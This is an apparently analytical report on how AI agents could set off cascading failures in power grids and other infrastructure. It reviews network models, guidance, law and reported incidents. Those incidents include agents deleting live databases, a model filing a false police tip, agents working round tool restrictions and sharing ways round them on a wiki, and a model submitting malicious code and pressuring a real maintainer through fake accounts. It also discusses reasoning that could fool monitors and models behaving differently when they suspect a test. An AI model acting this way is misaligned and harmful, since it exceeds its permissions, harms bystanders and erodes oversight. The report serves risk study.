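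A shared flaw usually makes many sites fail on the same day only if something triggers it at all of them. For example, agents that all misread frozen sensors will err together only when the cold reaches all their sites. A software update, a clock change or a supplier's bulletin could also be the trigger. Emergencies are especially worrying because they put many sites in the same unusual conditions at once, when the grid may already be under strain. In percolation models, a healthy network collapses only after a large initial shock, and a shared error is one way AI could cause such a shock.

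#### How similar are the errors of different models?

Using several models makes the largest failures much rarer but medium-sized ones more common. Suppose that four unrelated models run 25 sites each, and that each model has a fault with the same daily chance, 0.0005, of disabling all its sites at once. Some group of 25 sites then fails about once in 500 days, but all 100 almost never fail together. This is an improvement if the wider system can cope with losing 25 sites.

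The benefit depends on the models failing independently, and several studies suggest that they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set, against 13 per cent by chance. On the second set the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. A utility that picks the best model from each supplier may therefore get less variety than it expects.

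*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. All the models were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions. If 15 models each got half the questions wrong independently, they would all be wrong on about 3 in 100,000.

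Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A tempting wrong answer misleads people too, so comparing the models' agreement with random choice sets a low standard. The answer key can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of those questions all 37 gave the same answer. Flaws in the test explained some of the agreement.

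These percentages undermine the assumption that models from different suppliers make independent errors. They can't replace the 5 per cent in the calculation above, because they mostly measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and answering exam questions is very different from running a pumping station. If half of each model's shared fault were common to all four models, all 100 sites would fail together once in 4,000 days. Using four models instead of one would then only halve the frequency of the worst event.

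The same problem weakens another popular safeguard, having a second agent check the first. ASD's ACSC recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. But when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated the less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Suppose an agent errs in 1 per cent of its actions. If the checker misses a tenth of the errors, 1 action in 1,000 is both wrong and approved. If it misses half of them because it tends to make the same mistakes, 1 in 200 is. A conventional program that calculates power flows may be a better check on a switching plan than another language model, because it is likely to fail for different reasons.

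Staged rollout helps whether or not the models are similar. If a new version runs at five of 100 sites for a month before the rest receive it, a fault that appears in that month affects only those five. A fault that appears only in a heatwave may go unnoticed in the trial and reach all 100.

### Agents that are sensible alone and unstable together

Agents can also cause a failure without any of them making an obvious mistake. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines three agents that manage a database. One adds capacity when the database slows down, one saves money by removing capacity that looks idle, and one routes traffic. Two minutes after a slowdown, the database is down, even though every logged decision looks reasonable.

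Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that each server can handle 100 requests a second:

| Event | Servers | Requests per second | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database slows down | 10 | 900 | 90% |
| The capacity agent doubles the servers | 20 | 900 | 45% |
| The cost agent sees idle servers and orders eight to shut down | 20 | 900 | 45% |
| The routing agent sees quick responses and sends more traffic | 20 | 1,500 | 75% |
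| The shutdown order takes effect | 12 | 1,500 | 125% |

Every reading was accurate when the agent took it, but the cost agent's decision took effect after a delay, and traffic changed in the meantime. The capacity agent now orders more servers, the cost agent later finds them idle, and the loop can begin again. Giving one agent control of both cost and capacity would help, as would a rule against removing servers until the last change has had time to take effect.

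A disturbance in such a loop fades if the loop's gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as with the branching ratio. The gain is the size of the disturbance that comes back divided by the size of the one that set out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both their prices for a biology textbook reached $24 million. Programs need little capability to create a loop with a gain above 1. If one charges 2 per cent less than its rival, and the rival charges 25 per cent more than the first, both prices rise by 22.5 per cent each round.

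The textbook pricing case really happened, but the database case is a hypothetical scenario from Vaccaro, whose company sells monitoring software. Vaccaro also cites three real outages from 2025, at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare. At Cloudflare, a permissions change made a database return duplicate results, which made a file too large for another program to accept. All three outages involved ordinary automation. Vaccaro describes the parts as working correctly, but Microsoft's failure involved a dormant bug. The outages are good evidence that automated systems can interact badly, but they don't show that AI agents have caused an outage in this way.

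Information can also degrade as it passes between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could correctly answer about 96 per cent of factual questions about the articles, but by the eighth rewrite it answered less than 60 per cent correctly. Each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of what was left. The experiment tested an old model rewriting for teenagers or for humour, and current models would probably lose less when passing on a fault report. A long chain of agents could still lose an important detail.

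#### A smart grid full of agents

The most detailed scenario for electricity is in Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Its agents run household appliances and batteries, combine homes into "virtual power plants", trade electricity, and help grid operators with forecasts and congestion. The study traces four ways in which this could go wrong:

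- **Herding.** An optimistic forecast leads some trading agents to buy. The price rises, which attracts agents that follow trends, and news of the rise attracts more.
- **Tacit collusion.** Pricing agents learn that rivals match their increases, so prices stay high without any agreement.
- **Chaotic markets.** Trend followers, agents that bet against trends, and agents that send misleading signals produce swings that nobody can predict.
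- **Private signals.** Agents develop efficient ways to communicate that people can't read. A small fault or a false message then breaks their coordination, and operators can't tell why.

In the scenario, the breakdown of coordination ends in a large blackout. Darius and colleagues cite measurements of only parts of this sequence. One study of competing charging stations found moderate collusion between simulated pricing agents, and another found herding in energy markets during crises and extreme swings in the oil price. In a third, more encouraging study, agents that chose when to communicate sent up to 30–40 per cent fewer messages and kept the voltage at least as stable. As real-world evidence of the pricing problem, Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competitors.

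A blackout caused by a disorderly market is still hypothetical, since grid operators hold reserves to balance supply and demand however prices move. Darius and colleagues also cite Italy's 2003 blackout as a case where the power and communications networks each caused failures in the other, but the official investigation doesn't support that account.

Devices that respond to the same signal could start a cascade more directly. Suppose a price crosses a threshold and a million home batteries each switch within a second from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts. The balance between supply and demand shifts by 10 gigawatts, which is enough to black out the whole grid at the lowest inertia in Titz and colleagues' zero-emission simulations. If the batteries instead responded at random moments over ten minutes, the shift would average only 17 megawatts a second. Adding a random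 delay is cheap and works however intelligent the batteries' software is.

### Action faster than human supervision

An agent that makes one change every ten seconds makes 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who needs two minutes to check each change can review 240, or one in twelve. The supervisor must accept the rest unchecked, slow the agent down, or check less carefully. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can "outpace human monitoring capability", so that errors and malicious behaviour go unnoticed.

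Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in infrastructure partly by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. Damage grows throughout that period. If an agent makes six wrong changes a minute and someone stops it after ten minutes, engineers must find and undo 60 changes, perhaps while other systems are reacting to those changes.

The case for this route rests more on argument than on measurement. Protective relays already act quickly without human approval, and they do so fairly safely because each has a narrow job and engineers can test how it will respond. An agent that can choose among thousands of commands is much harder to test. But banning fast automated action would also be dangerous, because some failures, like the Spanish grid collapse of 2025, happen too quickly for people to stop by hand.

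A speed limit on an agent's actions makes more sense if it depends on how easily someone can reverse each action. An agent could reduce its own output or return to a known safe setting at once, but would have to wait before deleting a backup or disconnecting a substation. Limits on the number of changes per minute give people time to notice a pattern. A short automatic pause can also work, as the five-second trading halt did in the 2010 flash crash.

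Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Someone who has approved 500 correct requests may not read the next one closely, and CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses. Approval is most useful when requests are rare and the approver has time to check each one against another source.

### Deliberate attack

An attacker can weaken safeguards first and then strike when a failure will spread furthest. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. According to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), they said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They also said that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered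 cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

AI lowers the barriers to attack, which means more attackers, including some who could not have managed alone. It also lets a capable group work on many targets at once, which may matter more for cascades because infrastructure absorbs one failure much better than several.

Agents can also spread an attack to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated networks of up to a million AI agents, in which harmful instructions passed from one agent to another during routine exchanges. If each compromised agent affects one new agent per round, the number doubles each round and reaches a million in 20 rounds. This is a true cascade, unlike a flaw shared by copies of one model, so barriers between the agents would stop it. However, the experiment was a simulation, and the agents did not run any infrastructure.

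#### Dubber and Lazar's case

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the fullest argument that AI could cause an infrastructure catastrophe without being superintelligent. They consider agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations with no human involvement. States have a reason to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A smaller power might want an agent that retaliates automatically if its government is destroyed. Competition could push states to deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

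Software that escapes human control can copy itself, whereas an escaped robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar argue that surviving copies could restore the ones that defenders remove. As an invented example, if defenders had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, their chance of finding them all would be about 0.004 per cent. Self-copying software could therefore prevent recovery as well as cause the first failure, because a remaining copy could attack a system again after engineers restart it.

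The argument assumes a great deal of skill, mostly on the part of the people who build the weapon. Dubber and Lazar expect well-resourced states to combine several specialised AI systems. The finished agent would also have to make its final operational decisions alone, and in 2025 they called this the weakest link. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Their argument concerns losing control of a purpose-built weapon, so it gives little support to the idea that a utility's error-prone assistant could cause similar harm by accident.

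Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that such an agent would be too fragile to work. Computer networks follow strict rules, so software can operate in them more easily than a robot can on a battlefield. The malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt to what they found, yet in 2017 they spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage, which shows that a program needs little intelligence to spread widely. But neither attack shut down essential services across a large region for weeks, and Dubber and Lazar explain how an agent would survive in computer networks better than they explain how it would keep a power grid from recovering. Large AI models also need powerful computers, which may make copies of the agent easier to find. Dubber and Lazar reply that thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data have gone unnoticed.

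They recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in a water system can't reach the power system, keeping manual controls that work when the network is down, and storing essential records and recovery plans offline. They acknowledge that this advice is old and that many operators have not followed it, partly because of the cost. These measures also work against human attackers and honest mistakes.

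### Official guidance and law

CISA (2026) announced the Five Eyes guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Organisations should also consider whether a simpler solution would do. If they do use an agent, they should:

- start with little access and autonomy, and extend them in stages;
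- make the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain;
- isolate it from other systems, and keep it from altering its own logs;
- keep a tested way to return to an earlier version.

These measures would limit most of the failures described above, but the guidance isn't binding, and "low-risk" is hard to judge in infrastructure. For example, a mistake in a seemingly harmless task like scheduling maintenance could leave too few black-start stations available. The risk of a task can also change with the weather.

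The European Union's binding AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must assess and reduce the risks, document the system, build in automatic logging, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. People must be able to oversee and stop the system, and the organisation using it must give that job to someone with the right training and authority.

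These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems of this kind and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

The Act's definition of safety components may also exclude agents that schedule repairs or trade electricity, because the preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as monitors of water pressure. The Act requires the systems it does cover to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. A supplier can test for some of these errors, but not for those involving agents that other companies have yet to install.

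## What have AI agents done when given access to real systems?

Most of these routes to a cascade are still hypothetical, but AI agents have already caused accidents on live systems. They have deleted databases, sent a false tip to a police website and tried to tamper with a stranger's software. Each documented accident harmed or threatened a company, a website or a software project, and none is known to have cut off anyone's electricity, water or telephone.

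### Where does AI have authority today?

AI does several kinds of work on infrastructure. The danger of each depends largely on what lies between a wrong output and the equipment.

| Use | What the AI produces | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | A number | Reserves, and the people or programs that use the forecast |
| Advice to operators | A summary or recommendation | An operator who checks it |
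| Automatic control | A setting, usually within a narrow range | Fixed limits and protective relays |
| Cloud operations | Commands that change running software | Permissions, and any approval the company requires |

Forecasting is usually the safest use of AI. If demand is 40,000 megawatts and the forecast was 2 per cent too low, the grid is 800 megawatts short. Operators hold reserves for such gaps. The risk grows if many companies rely on the same forecast.

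Language models in infrastructure mostly advise, as CISA's guidance suggests. The Five Eyes agencies' remark that agents "increasingly operate" there is weak evidence that agents control grids, because it could describe either a month's trial in one office or routine use at a hundred sites.

Staff may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. Thapa and colleagues call this "shadow AI" and give examples such as asking a public chatbot to diagnose a fault, write code or analyse an incident. A utility that has never approved an AI agent could therefore still be acting on AI advice that nobody has reviewed or logged.

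The clearest evidence of agents with direct authority comes from cloud computing. Amazon's engineers have used its coding agent, Kiro, on live systems that customers rely on. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. However, the technology site The Decoder quotes a senior employee of Amazon's cloud division who said engineers had let an agent fix a problem "without intervention". A company's rules for an agent may therefore differ from how its staff use it.

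### Agents that deleted live systems

The employee was talking about outages that the *Financial Times* had reported. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed in a region of mainland China. According to CRN, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" and not AI. A misconfigured role had given too much access, and the company said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It also said the failure affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems.

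The two accounts are compatible, because the role permitted the deletion and Kiro, if the newspaper is right, chose to carry it out. An ordinary tool with the same access would have deleted nothing until someone typed the command. Amazon's explanation does identify the easier problem to fix, since a company can restrict an agent's permissions more reliably than it can improve the agent's judgement.

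The dispute over a second outage is harder to settle. Several Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, and one called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud is "entirely false". The employees are anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells both tools.

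Customers of AI companies have had worse losses. In April 2026 an agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Nobody can notice and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so a person would have to approve it beforehand, or the system would have to keep deleted data recoverable for a few days.

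Three months later, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The model admitted the mistake, but backups recovered only part of the data. Separate passwords are a simple defence, because a password that opens only the test database can't be used to delete the live one, even if the agent confuses the two.

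Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

Such accidents may be fairly common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in a high count. It is also hard to judge from the count how risky an agent is without knowing how many agents were in use.

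### Government websites and a false police tip

Anthropic has published several reports on its own models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
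- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than incidents it disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each agency. It didn't publicly name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment.

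The most widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent tasks and carry them out on random web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them.

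The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. The spam filter worked without anyone knowing that an AI had written the tip. Like a protective relay, it responded to what arrived, so it didn't depend on the sender's intentions or on Anthropic's monitoring. But a more convincing tip might have got through, and detectives might then have followed a false lead for nearly three months.

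Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. Persistence would be bad in a control room, where the obstacle may be a safety interlock.

In September 2026, researchers from the group Collusion found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) explains that the agents were doing timed research and were only supposed to read the internet. They found a way to write to the wiki, then used it to exchange answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several websites.

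By contrast, Anthropic says that each incident it reported in September involved a single copy of Claude that never tried to coordinate with other agents. Of these cases, the wiki posts come closest to showing spread between agents, because a trick that one agent discovered could reach the rest. The trick spread among one company's agents doing similar work, and it didn't break the systems they were using.

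### A hacking exercise that reached a real person

The most serious incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agents also had access to the real internet, which was standard in AISI's tests at the time, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

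One of the models was Mythos 5, among Anthropic's most capable. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. AISI (2026) says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times across several models. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and the other models combined did so in one of their 79 (about 1 per cent). All the runs used the same exercise, so these percentages may not hold for other tasks.

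This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. If it had worked, anyone who used the project could have received the malicious code, much as CrowdStrike's customers all received the same faulty update. Of the agent incidents described here, this one had the clearest route to many organisations at once, though its reach would have depended on who used the software.

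#### Did the model know that its target was real?

Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. On long tasks, a model works from summaries of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no harm.

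With 16 such facts added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every trial, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 trials, or 12 per cent. A company would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, where it might influence the agent more than it would in a summary.

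Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Such reasoning can also mislead supervisors. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning contained an excuse for its actions.

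Like the agent that destroyed the developer's database, this one treated something real as if it were a test. Grid operators train on simulators built to look like the real control system, so an agent that worked on both could make the same error. A written warning would help, but giving the agent no connection to the live system during training would be safer.

### Would a weaker model do the same?

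The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and another AI model simulated the computers the agent was trying to reach. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
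|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, apparently because Opus 5.5 mostly judged that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly judged that it wouldn't work. Järviniemi and colleagues think that models that hold back because they expect to fail might attack more often where attacking is easier. They also link the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, partly to growing ability.

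The low scores of newer Anthropic models are encouraging, but these models may have behaved well because they suspected that their behaviour was being tested. They suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs it concluded that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

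This evidence suggests that deliberately attacking someone else's system takes considerable skill, and that weak models will often fail at it. But an agent needs little skill to damage a system it can already access. Haiku 4.5 only had to fill in a form, and deleting a database takes one command. Weak models could therefore still cause accidents in infrastructure where companies give them enough access.

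A skilled agent can also be unreliable. Mythos 5 was good at hacking, but it misjudged whom it was allowed to hack, and knowing this is a basic part of a professional tester's job. Such an agent is still only moderately capable in the sense used here, but it may be more dangerous than a less skilled one because it can carry out a bad decision competently.

The exercises could not measure a cascade because they ended when the agent tried to deliver the code, and no second system depended on the target. They also compared models only with each other, so they give no figure for how often human testers attack bystanders. To measure spread, researchers would need to simulate at least two systems that rely on each other, such as a power grid and its telephone network, and give human operators the same faults. The simulation would have to include old equipment, missing data and machines that can't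 be switched off for testing, which Thapa and colleagues list among the operating conditions that AI security research often leaves out.

### What people have done without AI

Saboteurs attacked two substations in Germany in the week before the discovery of the wiki posts became public. At Turnow-Preilack in Brandenburg, according to Machine, they caused two short circuits on extra-high-voltage lines and temporarily shut down a generating unit at the Jänschwalde power station. A few hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units totaling 4,200 megawatts. Investigators had not established who was responsible or whether the attacks were connected.

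Electricity supply nevertheless remained stable. The frequency formula that Titz and colleagues used shows why this is plausible. Suppose that all 4,200 megawatts disappeared at once, when the European grid held 367 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the lowest value in their reference case. The frequency would change by

50 × 4.2 / (2 × 367) = 0.29 hertz per second,

well below the rate of 1 hertz per second at which they assume a blackout. The three losses of generation that began the Iberian collapse in 2025 came to 2,010 megawatts, less than half as much, but the grid there already had a voltage problem.

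In a few hours, these saboteurs did more damage to a power grid than any AI agent is known to have done. They needed no advanced software, but they had to reach each site in person, which limits how many substations a small group can attack in a day. An agent with remote access to many substations wouldn't have that limit. No public record shows that a utility has given an agent such access.

Ordinary mistakes by people have also had much larger effects than agents' mistakes. In 2023, contract workers deleted critical files from the air traffic system, which stopped flights across the United States. Their action was much like the deletion at PocketOS. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems as the main causes of the year's largest cloud failures.

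None of this shows that agents are safer than people, because far more people than agents have had access to critical systems, and for much longer. A fair comparison would use errors per task for people and agents with the same permissions.

### Which of the four premises have come true?

| Premise | Has it happened? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get access to systems that matter | Yes in cloud computing; the evidence for direct control of grids is weak | Amazon's use of Kiro on production systems |
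| An agent's error or harmful act starts a failure there | Yes, on a small scale | Deleted databases; the Amazon outage, whose cause is disputed |
| The failure spreads into other sectors | No known case | – |
| Protection and recovery both fail | Only inside single organisations | Backups that restored part of a developer's data |

No AI agent's failure is publicly known to have spread from one infrastructure sector to another. There is no public evidence that an agent caused the outages of November 2026, and according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), those outages were probably unrelated to each other.

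The lack of a known case is better evidence that large failures haven't happened than that small ones haven't. A newspaper made the Amazon outage widely known, and the Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip for 81 days, so other small accidents have probably stayed private. A failure that spread from a cloud company to a power grid would be much harder to hide.

Even a complete record of small accidents would not rule out rare large ones. If Cyera's 188 cases were independent and none had spread to another sector, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1.6 per cent of such accidents spread this way. If agents then caused 10,000 similar accidents, a rate just below that limit would mean that about 160 spread to another sector.

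## How far can models and past disasters be extrapolated to AI?

The accidents that AI agents have caused so far are too few and too small to show how often one might spread between sectors. Any estimate has to rely on network models and on disasters that did not involve AI. These are a fair guide to how a failure spreads once it has started, because a grid responds to an open breaker in the same way whoever opened it. They are a worse guide to how many failures will start at once, and a poor guide to what happens when the cause keeps acting while engineers try to repair the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a first failure, its spread and the failure to recover each need separate evidence.

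### How AI errors differ from random failures

Most percolation models remove nodes at random. Copies of one AI model may all make the same error, an agent may repeat an error hundreds of times, and an attacker may direct an agent at the components that matter most. In all these cases the first shock is larger or worse placed than percolation models assume, which raises the risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes between the danger of using a single AI model throughout critical infrastructure and the danger of several models failing together. Using several suppliers only partly removes the danger, because their models share many errors.

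Other differences lower the risk. In percolation models, a removed node never comes back, but a wrong command usually leaves the equipment intact, and someone who notices the command can often reverse it. Blackouts also spread unusually fast because a grid stores very little electricity. Darius and colleagues note that a virus attack on a gas network would have different consequences from one on a power station because gas would remain in the pipes. Extrapolating from blackouts therefore overstates how quickly gas, water or food supplies would fail, but it doesn't overstate how badly people would need them after a month.

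AI could also create links that were absent from past disasters. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that control the water supply for cooling the data centres that AI systems run in. If the AI failed, the water could stop, and the data centre would overheat and shut down more AI. None of the four large blackouts involved such a loop, so we can't use them to estimate how strong its effect would be. According to the same paper, AI in closed or weakly connected settings would probably pose less severe risks, so the severity depends heavily on how companies install it.

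### What is missing from the evidence?

Companies often keep their network data secret, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. The resulting gaps could cause a model to underestimate a system's fragility, by omitting a cable the system depends on, or to overestimate it, by omitting a backup generator.

Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, called the evidence on cascades between infrastructures "extremely scarce" and turned to news reports of incidents. They found that cascades were not rare, but that they followed a few one-way paths around energy and telecoms, and most stopped quickly. News reports favour dramatic incidents, so they may exaggerate how often failures cascade. They should also exaggerate how far cascades go, which makes the finding that most stopped quickly more convincing.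 But the study is 15 years old, and companies have since moved much of their work to a few cloud providers.

Official investigations are even more selective, because faults that don't cause a blackout don't get long reports. Three of the four large blackouts had small triggers, which shows that a small fault can cause a large blackout, but not how often it does. If 10,000 lines failed each year and one failure every 20 years led to a major blackout, the chance per line failure would be 1 in 200,000, yet every blackout report would describe a small trigger.

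### What do 70 quiet years tell us?

Suppose that no uncontained cascade has occurred anywhere in the past 70 years. If the chance of one in any given year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁷⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) = 0.042, or about 4 per cent a year.

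Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n quiet years, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Chance per year | Chance of 70 quiet years | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 2% |
| 1% | 49% | 18% |
| 4.2% | 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 88% |

The risk could be far below this limit. The record makes a rate of 10 per cent very hard to believe, but it barely helps to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, and a government would want to prepare quite differently for those two rates.

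Counting countries separately doesn't lower the limit for the world as a whole. Fifty countries over 70 years provide 3,500 country-years, which lowers the limit for each country to about 0.09 per cent a year, but the fifty limits still add up to about 4 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. Puerto Rico's outage after Hurricane Maria was mostly storm damage and not a cascade, but including it gives one event in 70 years and raises the upper limit to about 6.8 per cent a year.

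#### Has the system changed?

The calculation assumes a constant rate. If better engineering has halved the rate every 20 years, the early decades were the most dangerous, so their quiet record is stronger evidence that the rate is low today. The upper limit on today's rate would then be about 1 per cent a year. If growing dependence between sectors has doubled the rate every 20 years, the limit would be about 11 per cent.

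AI agents are a more abrupt change. If their arrival made the older record irrelevant, and they have had serious access to infrastructure for two years, we have only two years of relevant evidence. The absence of a catastrophic cascade in that time would put an upper limit of 78 per cent on the annual probability of one, which is too high to be of much use.

It's hard to say how much has changed. *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that experts pointed to growing interconnection as well as AI after the outages of November 2026. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) adds ageing equipment, which suggests new pressures are acting on old weaknesses. Walker thinks the outages may have exposed shared vulnerabilities.

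The older record is still useful because it includes many ordinary faults that the system absorbed. If agents add a tenth as many serious faults as already occur, the record implies that they add at most a tenth of 4 per cent to the risk, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. This holds only if the agents' faults resemble ordinary ones, which mostly happen singly and in scattered places, and if agents haven't weakened protection or repair. Shared and targeted errors matter most, but they don't meet the first condition, so the 70 quiet years offer the least reassurance about them.

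### Near misses and heavy tails

The Texas grid nearly collapsed in February 2021. Near misses like this happen more often than catastrophes, so counting them seems likely to give a better estimate of the risk.

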